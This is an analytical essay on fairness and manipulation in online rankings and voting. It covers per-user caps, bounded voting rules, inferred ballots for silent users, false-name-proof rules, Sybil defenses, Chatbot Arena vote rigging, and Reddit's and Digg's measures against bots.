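ARIA (2025), the record industry body that compiles Australia's music charts, applies a similar rule to purchases. If a fan buys four vinyl copies of the same version of an album in one transaction, ARIA counts one sale wherever the shop's data allow it. For downloads, it counts the number of different customers who bought each product. But ARIA adds together the sales of an album's variants without limiting their number, so a fan who buys four different editions seems to count four times. This gives record companies a reason to release more editions. In Britain, the Official Charts Company's *Rules for Chart Eligibility* (2020) limited this for singles by combining sales from at most three physical formats.

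### A cap on each person's clicks

A cap counts a person's clicks up to a limit c. In the example, Y leads if c is below 12, the two posts tie at 12, and X leads above that. With a cap of 10, each heavy user still has more than three times the weight of a light user. If both heavy users and one light user choose X, X wins by 23 to 21, with three supporters against seven. If one of the heavy users then swaps preferences with a light supporter of Y, Y wins by 28 to 16.

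A cap restores anonymity only if everyone who takes part reaches it. In the example, a cap of 3 does this and gives X 6 and Y 24. On a real site, somebody will have clicked only once, so the cap would have to be 1. Any higher cap would ignore clicks above the limit but still reward people for reaching it.

Music charts cap how many plays count per listener because fans play songs on repeat to push them up the chart. Shortly before streams first counted toward the British singles chart in 2014, Netimperative (2014) reported that there would be controls on excessive plays of a song. According to BuzzJack, a fan forum, only ten plays of a song per user per day count on each streaming service. Someone who plays a song 20 times on Spotify and 20 times on Apple Music in one day would therefore contribute 20 plays. The forum is the only source here for the figure of ten. Official Charts gives the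 rates for converting streams into sales in its public account of how it compiles the chart, but mentions no limit per listener.

With a daily cap of ten, people could still have very unequal influence. Over a chart week, one person could add 70 plays to a song on one service, or 140 across two, while a casual listener might add three. In the ten-user example, the cap would put Y ahead if the heavy users made all their clicks on one day, but would change nothing if they spread those clicks over a week.

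The British chart also weights listeners by whether they pay. One purchase equals 100 streams by paying subscribers or 600 streams on free, ad-supported services. A subscriber's play therefore counts as much as six plays by someone on a free service, and swapping their choices can change the chart even if both play the same number of songs.

ARIA's definition of an eligible stream sets no limit on plays per listener. The play must last long enough to earn a royalty, the listener must have requested it, and on YouTube the listener must be logged in. Recorded Music NZ's *Chart Rules* (2025) exclude plays under 30 seconds and songs that an algorithm chose. They also treat streaming "in ways which do not reflect genuine consumer choice" as a possible breach. A ban like this covers more kinds of manipulation than a per-listener limit, but somebody has to judge which listening is genuine.

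When converting streams into album sales, both compilers reduce the stream counts of an album's two most-streamed tracks to the average of the next eight, so that one or two hits can't carry the album up the chart. However, this doesn't limit the influence of a fan who plays every track 50 times.

### Dividing by each person's total

If a site divides each person's clicks by that person's total, everyone has one vote to spread over the posts. This method passes the swap test, as Section 4 showed. It also keeps heavy users from gaining influence by clicking many different posts. If the heavy users each click 20 different posts by publisher X, each post gets a twentieth of a vote from each of them, and X still gets 2 votes against 8.

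Dividing each person's clicks by their total discards that total, which indicates how reliable each share is. It also gives a click more weight when the person clicks on little else. Suppose six people each click Y once along with 19 other posts, and a seventh person clicks only X. Y gets 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 votes and X gets 1. With one vote per person per post, Y would win 6 to 1. A site that wants its readers to explore may not want to penalize them for doing so.

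Each user's click total has to cover the same period as the ranking. If a site divides each user's clicks by their total for that day and then adds up a week, a heavy user who spreads 20 clicks over seven days gets seven votes, and a light user who visits on only one day gets one. X then wins 14 to 8.

### The logarithm of each person's count

If a user's contribution is ln(1 + clicks), each click adds less than the one before. The first adds 0.69 and the twentieth about 0.05. A heavy user who clicks X 20 times contributes 3.0, and a light user who clicks Y 3 times contributes 1.4.

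This reduces the violation but doesn't eliminate it. If the two heavy users and two light ones choose X, X wins by 8.9 to 8.3, although six of the ten people prefer Y. If a heavy supporter of X then swaps preferences with a light supporter of Y, Y wins.

The logarithm keeps some information about how strongly users feel and doesn't need an arbitrary cutoff. But a user's weight can still grow without limit. One user would need 65,535 clicks to match the combined weight of the eight light users, which is impractical for a person but easy for a script.

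With the logarithm, a first click counts more than later ones, so people can gain influence by making more first clicks. If the site takes the logarithm for each post separately, one person's 20 clicks on 20 posts by the same publisher add 13.9 to the publisher's total, compared with 3.0 for 20 clicks on one post. Spreading the clicks over 20 accounts has the same effect, and every other method in the table also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

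### Bounding each person's effect on a score

A site can limit how far one person can move the result instead of limiting what goes into a score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies sites with a huge number of items, most of which get scores from only a few people. It requires a property called Lipschitz resilience, under which removing any one voter changes each item's overall score by less than a fixed amount L. A group of F voters can then move an overall score by at most F × L.

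Neither the mean nor the median has this property. If only one person has scored an item, both are equal to whatever score that person chose. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a modified median, the number z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|,

where θ_n is voter n's score for the item and the sum includes only people who scored it. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The extra term pulls the result toward zero, and each voter pulls it toward their own score with the same strength, however extreme that score is. If n people all give an item the same positive score s, the result is n × L or s, whichever is smaller.

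This applies to the example if each person's clicks on a post count as a score and people who didn't click on it are left out. X then gets the smaller of 2L and 20, and Y gets the smaller of 8L and 3. With L = 0.3, X gets 0.6 and Y gets 2.4, which is 0.3 times the number of people who clicked each post, so heavy users have no more influence than anyone else. With L = 10, X gets 20 and Y gets 3, so the heavy users decide the result again. X ranks above Y once L exceeds 1.5.

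But even with a small L, the score eventually stops reflecting how many people clicked. With L = 0.3, a post scores 3 whether ten people or a thousand people clicked it three times each. The method is therefore better suited to star ratings, which measure how good people think an item is, than to a ranking by popularity.

Allouah and colleagues also give a version that becomes the ordinary average when enough people have voted. It moves scores that are too far from the modified median closer to it, and the permitted distance grows with the number of voters. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and L is 0.1, the result is the ordinary average once 800 people have scored the item.

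These methods discard much of the information about items few people have scored. If three people have seen a post and all love it, its score stays near zero, so authors benefit from finding more raters. The bound also applies to each item separately, so someone who scores 10,000 items can move all of them.

Another difficulty is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose everyone agrees that four films deserve 0, 1, 2 and 10. Half the voters have seen the films worth 0, 1 and 2, and the other half have seen those worth 0, 1 and 10. If the site rescales each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, the films worth 2 and 10 both get 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method can always recover preferences that everyone shares if it adjusts each voter's scores without looking at other voters' scores. Dividing a person's clicks on each post by their total clicks has a similar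 weakness, because a post's share depends on what else that person saw.

Their own algorithm, Mehestan, brings the scores to a common scale before applying the bounded methods. It recovers unanimous preferences if enough people have scored each item and if, for any two voters, there are at least two items that both have scored and to which each voter gave different scores. They conjecture that no method that bounds each voter's effect can recover preferences that only a majority shares.

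### Giving silent users a ballot

None of these methods counts people who do nothing. *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018) tries to include them. It treats a list such as Twitter's trending topics as the result of an election that the site repeats every few minutes, in which the hashtags are the candidates and using a hashtag is a vote for it.

The study used a 1% sample of American tweets from February to July 2017, which contained more than 230 million tweets by about 15 million users. On average, 0.052% of these users, or about 7,800 people, voted in each election cycle, and they had at least 3,000 hashtags to choose from. Only 35% of those voters voted exactly once. Most trending topics had the support of fewer than 150 people, or 0.001% of users.

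A 1% sample misses most of the people who use a hashtag in any quarter of an hour, so actual participation was probably higher. The 65% who voted more than once include people who used several different hashtags, which is closer to approval voting than to voting repeatedly for the same topic. Still, a small minority almost certainly chose the trending topics.

Chakraborty and colleagues want the election to satisfy anonymity, which they call equality of voice. They also want proportional representation, which gives a large enough group its share of the places, and "anti-plurality", which keeps out items that most users dislike. To count silent users, they infer every user's complete ranking of the candidates.

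The ratings for readers of the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen come from the time each reader spent on each story, relative to the average for that story. Each reader's results are divided into fifths to give ratings from 1 to 5, and the missing ratings are then predicted with matrix factorization. This method describes each reader and each story with a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products comes close to the known ratings.

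Most Twitter users post too little for a comparable method, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer users' interests from the accounts they follow. Someone who follows several football experts is probably interested in football, and a hashtag that several football experts use is probably about football. Each user's ranking orders hashtags by how closely their topics match the user's interests, except that any hashtags the user posted during the cycle go to the top.

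### Counting the ballots with a single transferable vote

One way to use these rankings is to pick the hashtags that the most users rank first. Chakraborty and colleagues prefer the single transferable vote, under which a ballot can move to a lower choice when its first choice can't use it. They illustrate it with 100 voters who choose two of five items. Items 1 and 2 are similar, items 3 and 4 are similar, and item 5 represents an extreme opinion:

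| Item | Voters who rank it first | Voters who rank it last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 | 22 | 78 |

Under plurality, items 1 and 5 win, although 78 voters rank item 5 last, because the supporters of items 3 and 4 split their votes. Under the single transferable vote, an item needs a quota of 34 votes, the smallest whole number that no more than two items can reach. The count goes as follows:

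1. No item has 34 votes, so item 2 drops out with 9. Assume that all its supporters rank item 1 second, which gives item 1 39 votes.
2. Item 1 wins a place and keeps 34 votes. Assume that the 5 surplus votes go to item 4, which then has 24.
3. Item 3 has 20 votes and item 5 has 22, so item 3 drops out. Its votes go to item 4, which now has 44 and wins the other place.

Item 5 gains no votes along the way, because everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it last.

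The 5 surplus votes decide whether item 3 or item 4 wins. If they had gone to item 3, it would have had 25 votes, item 4 would have dropped out with 19, and item 3 would have won. The algorithm Chakraborty and colleagues print removes 34 of item 1's 39 voters and passes on the votes of the other 5, but it doesn't specify which 34 to remove. If a computer removes them in the order of the user list, two supporters of item 1 who disagree about items 3 and 4 may be able to change the winner by swapping ballots, which would violate anonymity. Passing on 5/39 of each of the 39 votes avoids this.

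The protection against unpopular items also weakens as the list gets longer. With ten places, the quota is about one eleventh of the voters, or 9%, so a topic that 10% of users rank first is certain to get a place even if the other 90% rank it last. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which follows from proportional representation.

### How the methods compared

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the methods on Twitter data for July 2017, divided into 15-minute cycles. The candidates were the 1,000 hashtags whose use had risen most since the previous cycle, and they inferred ballots for a random sample of 300,000 users. They counted a user as satisfied if the method chose at least one of the user's top ten hashtags, and as disliking a hashtag if it was in the bottom tenth of the user's ranking.

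| Method | Users satisfied | Average share of users who dislike a chosen hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting (every use counts) | Under 50% | About 25% |
| Plurality (one vote per participant) | Under 50% | About 5% |
| Twitter's own trending topics | Under 50% | About 5% |
| Plurality with everyone's inferred ranking | Over 70% | Almost none |
| Single transferable vote with everyone's inferred ranking | Over 70% | Almost none |

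Ten hashtags drawn at random would satisfy about 10% of users, and on average 10% would dislike each one. By this measure, weighted voting chose hashtags that were more unpopular than a random selection.

The evidence for the bottom two methods is partly circular, because Chakraborty and colleagues measure satisfaction and dislike with the same inferred rankings that those methods use as ballots. A method that picks hashtags near the top of these rankings will do well on the test even if the rankings are wrong. At a participation rate of 0.052%, only about 156 of the 300,000 users would have cast a real vote in a cycle, and the rest of the votes were predicted.

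The comparison between weighted voting and plurality is more informative because neither method uses the inferred rankings to choose hashtags. Average dislike fell from about 25% under weighted voting to about 5% under plurality, which counts each participant once. This supports counting people instead of actions, although the dislike is still a prediction.

Another comparison uses the demographics of the people who tweeted each hashtag. Under almost all the methods, women were underrepresented among the users of more than 40% of the chosen hashtags, while men were underrepresented for only about 15%. With the single transferable vote, the figures for men and women were nearly equal. This is better evidence for the single transferable vote than the satisfaction scores are, because it doesn't rely on the inferred rankings to judge the result.

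There is little direct evidence that the inferred rankings are accurate. Ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in each of 15 cycles, and their average agreement with the inferred rankings was τ = 0.702. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, so about 85% of the pairs of hashtags were in the same order in both. Chakraborty and colleagues compare this with 0.317 for a random ordering, but a random ordering should average zero, so their baseline or calculation may be unusual. The volunteers were also active Twitter users, whereas the inference is mainly meant to represent silent ones.

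Inferred ballots can also bring back unequal influence. As with the recommenders in Section 4, people who read more stories have more effect on the matrix factorization. On Twitter, the experts who use a hashtag determine its topics, and therefore its place on millions of ballots. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a manipulator would need about one eleventh of all accounts to force a topic onto a list of ten. This assumes that the manipulator can't influence the other accounts' inferred rankings, for example through those experts.

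When an algorithm fills in ballots for silent users, even its accurate predictions aren't votes, because those users don't see the ballots and so can't correct them or abstain.

### Later tests of inferred votes

Public consultation platforms already infer missing votes, because nobody can read every proposal. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) describes how Polis fills in a missing vote with the average vote on that proposal before it sorts participants into opinion groups. Filling in votes this way would not change a ranking. If 100 silent readers joined the ten users and got their average preferences, they would split 20 to 80 between X and Y, in the same proportion as the ten.

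Lequeu and colleagues compared several inference methods on four real consultations, with almost 90,000 participants and a million votes, or about 11 votes per person. They hid some of the votes and checked each method's predictions against them. Methods that predicted individual votes about equally well differed substantially in how well they preserved the collective result.

In their example, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, but one proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%. This can happen if the errors are concentrated on that proposal and mostly go in the same direction. An average such as τ = 0.702 therefore doesn't show that the list of trending topics is right, because a few hashtags could be badly misplaced on most ballots.

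Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (*Generative AI voting*, 2024) tested language models as stand-ins for people who don't vote. They gave the models profiles of real voters and compared the models' choices with the voters' own. In American elections with two options, the choices matched 84.5% of the time. In a vote on which of many projects to fund with part of the budget of Aarau, a Swiss town, the match was about 6%. In an earlier survey with hypothetical projects, it was 28%. A list of trending topics with 1,000 candidates is much more like the Aarau vote than a two-party election.

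The collective results matched better than the individual choices, perhaps because some errors canceled out. The average match was 69.9% with proportional methods of choosing the winning projects. The stand-ins helped more when they replaced voters who seemed likely to abstain, judging by their survey answers about political engagement, digital skills and trust, than when they replaced voters at random. Accuracy fell most when Majumdar and colleagues left voters' stated project preferences out of the profiles, and a website usually has no such answers from its silent users. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini, are now old, and newer ones might do better.

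Neither study repeats the Twitter experiment, and both use past votes instead of testing inferred ballots on a live ranking.

A site can also ask people directly. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled 300,000 users because Twitter limited how much data they could request, but they point out that random samples of voters date back to ancient Athens. If a site asked 1,000 randomly chosen readers whether they preferred X or Y, and all of them answered, the result would be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. Every reader, silent or not, would have the same chance of selection, which satisfies the version of anonymity for rules that use chance. Some of the 1,000 won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. But unlike with clicks, the site knows whom it asked, so it can ask the people who didn't answer again or compare them with those who did. This method is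 too slow for trending topics but fast enough for a weekly or monthly ranking.

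## Making sure each account is one person

Limits such as one vote per person per post depend on a site being able to tell people apart, but most sites can only distinguish accounts. Suppose the site in the ten-user example, where two people prefer X and eight prefer Y, gives every account one vote. If one of X's supporters opens eight more accounts, those nine accounts are enough to outvote the eight supporters of Y, and X wins 10 to 8 if its other supporter also votes.

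This ranking passes the swap test if the voters are accounts but fails if they are people. When the person with nine accounts exchanges preferences with a supporter of Y, Y wins by 16 to 2.

### Why limits per user reward splitting

The logarithm rewards people who spread their clicks over several accounts (Section 7), and so do other limits. The table shows how much one person can add to X's score with 20 clicks, depending on how many accounts they use.

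| Method | 20 clicks from one account | One click from each of 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 20 | 20 |
| At most 10 clicks per account | 10 | 20 |
| Square root of clicks | 4.5 | 20 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + clicks) | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| One vote per account | 1 | 20 |

Only the plain sum gives users no reason to split their activity across accounts, because extra clicks from the same account work just as well. *Concave is the New Linear*, a 2026 paper on organizations that vote with crypto tokens, finds that splitting also defeats quadratic voting, where a holder's weight is the square root of their tokens. The square root is meant to restrain large holders, but a holder who spreads their tokens over enough wallets regains voting power proportional to their wealth.

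Unless a site checks that each person has only one account, it has to choose between favoring people who click a lot and favoring people who own many accounts.

### What a rule can do without checking anyone

Economists call voting under several invented identities false-name voting, and computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. One response is to look for a rule under which extra votes are useless. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, calls a rule anonymity-proof if it meets two conditions:

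- Participation: nobody ever benefits from not voting.
- False-name-proofness: nobody ever benefits from casting additional votes, whether or not these match the original one.

In "anonymity-proof", "anonymity" has its everyday meaning. Nobody can check who the voters are, and the rule is proof against what they might do as a result. Conitzer separately assumes that his rules satisfy anonymity in the sense of Section 1.

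We can show in a few steps that such a rule can do little when there are only two alternatives, X and Y. Let P(x, y) be the probability that X wins when X has x votes and Y has y, where x and y are both at least 1.

1. By participation, another vote for X can't lower P.
2. By false-name-proofness, it can't raise P either, since one of X's existing supporters could have cast it.
3. The number of votes for X therefore makes no difference, and the same argument applies to Y. So P(x, y) = P(1, 1).
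4. By neutrality, P(1, 1) is 1/2.

The best available rule elects an alternative that has all the votes and otherwise must toss a coin. The eight people who prefer Y therefore have no advantage over the two who prefer X. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that even 100 votes against 1 would end in a coin toss.

Conitzer's theorem applies when voters rank all the alternatives, however many there are. Under it, a neutral rule is anonymity-proof exactly when it works as follows. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two at random and picks the one that every vote ranks higher, or flips a fair coin between them if the votes disagree or there are none. Such a rule is useless for ranking 100 posts, because even a post that every reader puts first wins at most 2% of the time, the chance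 that a random pair includes it.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider rules without chance and a weaker form of false-name-proofness that only rules out gains from casting copies of one's own ballot. Suppose a voter adds a copy. By false-name-proofness, the voter likes the original outcome at least as much as the new one. By participation, the copy's owner, who has the same preferences, likes the new outcome at least as much as the original. With strict rankings, the two outcomes must be the same. Since a copy never changes the outcome, a site could replace any voter with a newcomer holding the same ballot, by adding the newcomer and then removing the original voter, and the outcome would stay the same.

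Every such rule is therefore anonymous in the sense of Section 1, and it can't also be neutral. Its outcome depends on which ballots are cast, not on how many people cast each one, which defeats most of the purpose of voting.

There is an exception for choosing a set of items, such as posts to feature, when each voter judges every item on its own merits. The rule can then select an item if anyone votes for it, or only if everyone does. Extra accounts don't help a voter under either rule, but the first lets one person get any item featured, and the second lets one person block any item.

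### When extra votes cost something

Opening an account takes some effort, and *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) shows that even a small effort helps deter extra votes. Everyone's first vote is free, and each extra vote takes effort worth c, on a scale where having one's favorite win is worth 1. If both alternatives have votes, the leader wins with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1. An alternative with all the votes wins outright. An extra vote raises the chance that the voter's favorite wins by at most c, so it is never worth more than the effort. With c = 0.05, Y's lead of six in the ten-user example gives it an 80% chance of winning.

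Wagman and Conitzer prove that this is the most responsive rule under their conditions, and that it almost always picks the majority's choice when there are enough voters. It uses chance only when the lead is below 1/(2c), which is 50 votes when c = 0.01. If a million people each voted by coin toss, the lead would be that small only about 4% of the time.

The weak point is that c, the price of a vote divided by what winning is worth, can be very small. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) quotes a price of two cents for a bought upvote. For a reader who would pay 20 cents to see a post on top, c is 0.1, and the rule can stop using chance once the lead reaches five. For a company that values the top place at $1,000, c is 0.00002, and the site, which has to set its rule for the company, would have to keep using chance until the lead reached 25,000.

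Supporters can also share the cost of an extra vote. If k people benefit and split the cost, each pays only c/k, so a rule that resists groups can let the vote raise their option's chance of winning by at most c/k. Y's chance in the ten-user example falls from 80% to 58%. The leader's chance then depends mainly on the ratio of the votes rather than the size of the lead, so having more voters no longer helps much. With c = 0.1, a two-to-one majority in a large electorate wins only about 57% of the time. This result is more relevant to a website because organized campaigns are a common reason for duplicate votes.

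### Protecting the status quo

Research on Sybil-resilient social choice tries to limit the harm that duplicate accounts can do, without requiring that they be useless. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies votes on a proposal to change the status quo. The goal is a rule that prevents fake voters from pushing through a change that most genuine voters oppose, but still lets genuine voters make a change if they all turn out for it. The paper's rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo.

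Suppose a community has 100 accounts. Ten are fake, 30 belong to genuine members who don't vote, and 60 belong to genuine members who do. The rule adds 40 votes to the status quo, one for each fake account and one for each abstainer. In the worst case, all the fakes support the change and all the abstainers oppose it. If g of the 60 voting members support the change, it passes when g + 10 exceeds (60 − g) + 40, so it needs more than 45 of them, a majority of the 90 genuine members. If all 60 support the change, it passes by 60 to 50 even when every fake account votes against it.

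Both guarantees are possible only if 3σ + 2μ < 1, where σ is the share of fake accounts and μ the share of genuine members who abstain. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better. They give 20% fake accounts and 20% abstention as a case that works, but 3σ + 2μ is then exactly 1, so the condition fails. Among 100 accounts, 60 genuine votes would face 20 fake and 40 imaginary ones, and the status quo would win the tie.

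On a website where nine in ten users are silent, the condition fails even with no fake accounts. If the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine members, the condition becomes 3σ + μ < 1, so fewer than a third of the voting accounts can be fake. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit of one third for communities where everybody votes. In the ten-user example, eight of the 18 accounts (44%) are fake, so these rules couldn't help. The random-sample assumption is also doubtful wherever heavy users want different things from everyone else.

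A designer needs an estimate of σ and a status quo. Meir and colleagues suggest estimating σ by checking a sample of accounts. Leaving a post off the front page could serve as the status quo, but there is no status quo when two new posts compete for first place.

### Checking only the accounts that matter

Conitzer and Yokoo describe a majority vote that checks identities only after the count, and only on the winning side. If the losing side has n votes, the site asks n + 1 of the winner's accounts for proof of identity. If any don't respond, it deletes them and starts again with the remaining votes. A person with several accounts can answer for only one of them.

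In the ten-user example, X leads by 10 to 8, so the site checks nine of X's accounts. At most two can respond, because only two people are behind them. That leaves X with two or three votes. The site then checks three or four of Y's eight honest supporters, and Y wins without the others having to identify themselves. The saving shrinks in a large, close contest. If a post wins by 100,000 to 90,000, the site has to check 90,001 people.

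A site can also use friendships to detect fake accounts. Someone can connect their fake accounts to one another but can't easily persuade strangers to befriend them, so the fakes connect to the rest of the network through only one account. The site can exclude accounts that connect to known members only in this way, but this would also exclude some real people with few friends on the site.

### Rigging a leaderboard

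On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote on pairs of language models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred strategic new votes could improve a chosen model's ranking. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved a small model up one place, while rigged voting moved it up 15. The researchers warned the site in September 2024 and never cast rigged votes on the real leaderboard.

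Part of this reflects how fragile close rankings are even when nobody cheats. But deliberate votes all push in one direction, while ordinary ones mostly cancel out. The site's defenses include:

- limits on the number of votes per day from one internet address
- software that looks for bots and unusual voting patterns
- discarding votes when a model's answer reveals its name

A daily limit can stop a campaign that needs tens of thousands of votes, but it is much less effective against one that needs a few hundred, which a small group could cast within the limit. Min and colleagues tested several defenses and concluded that Chatbot Arena needs stronger ones. Verifying that each voter is a different person wouldn't be enough, because the site lets the same person vote many times. It would also have to limit each person's total weight.

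### What sites did in 2026

Digg, a link-sharing site where users vote stories up, shut down in March 2026, about two months after its relaunch. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers arrived within hours of the launch and that "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" now make up a meaningful part of the internet. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes Mezzell as writing that "none of it was enough", because the company could no longer trust that its votes were real. A chief executive may prefer to blame bots for a failed launch, and TechSpot mentions other difficulties, including Digg's years out of the public eye. But a new site is especially vulnerable to false votes because it has few genuine ones to outweigh them.

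Reddit is larger and takes a lighter approach. According to PPC Land, its post of March 25, 2026, "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", announced labels for permitted automated accounts and checks for suspicious ones. Most users never face a check. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists passkeys, Face ID and World ID among the verification methods, and reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. In October, Reddit announced that people would have to log in to read the site, partly to reduce automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

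These measures check whether a human is present. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, described Face ID and Touch ID this way in remarks quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). A person with nine accounts can pass such a check nine times, so it doesn't ensure one vote per person. It does stop one program from running thousands of accounts unattended, which is probably the more urgent problem.

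### Whom each safeguard excludes

| Safeguard | What nine accounts would take | Whom it excludes | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Nine numbers | People without a number of their own, such as those who share a family phone | The site can often trace the account to a name |
| Minimum account age | Opening them early and waiting | Newcomers, for a time | Almost none |
| Face ID or passkey | Passing nine times | People without a suitable device | Low, since the face or fingerprint data stay on the device |
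| Proof of personhood | Credentials from eight other people | People who can't reach the place of registration or won't submit to a scan | Depends on what the issuer keeps |
| Identity document | Documents from eight other people | People without papers, and those who can't risk being named | High |
| Payment per account or vote | Paying nine times | People with little money | A payment record |

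A minimum account age is the easiest safeguard to apply, but also the easiest to plan around. *Concave is the New Linear* notes that in token voting, waiting periods deter hasty attacks but not attackers who prepare months ahead. Age limits also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage because other people create fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick showing that this distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are easy to get.

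Selling votes gives wealthier people more weight, and even Mill rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes. The organizers of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" poll sold additional votes, though Conitzer and Yokoo observe that using another email address was much cheaper. A one-time fee per account is fairer than a price per vote, but it still excludes some people, and a company can pay it many times.

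Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential, for example through an eye scan or through gatherings where everyone registers at the same moment. It comes closest to what anonymity among people requires. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) notes that no such system is widely adopted yet, and that the credentials work only if their owners don't sell them. If renting a credential costs less than the extra vote is worth, one person can again cast several votes.

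Identity documents are more familiar, but users resent handing them over. In December 2026, Reddit announced age checks for accounts it suspects belong to minors. Sanders (2026), in *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*, reports that many users threatened to delete their accounts rather than show government ID. Those checks were for age, not voting, but a site that required ID from every voter could expect at least as much resistance, and anyone who left would no longer be counted.

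A site can better protect users' privacy by keeping the identity check separate from the vote. Friedman and Resnick showed how to use standard cryptography to issue free names that users can't replace with new ones. Somebody still has to confirm once that each applicant is new, but the site that counts the votes doesn't need to learn who they are.

A platform can also check fewer people by polling 1,000 randomly chosen accounts to rank posts, as in Section 7. Only the owners of those accounts need to prove who they are. Someone who owns 10,000 of a million accounts would receive about ten invitations but could accept only one. The method does little about small-scale cheating, because a person with nine accounts has nine times the usual chance of an invitation and will almost never receive two.
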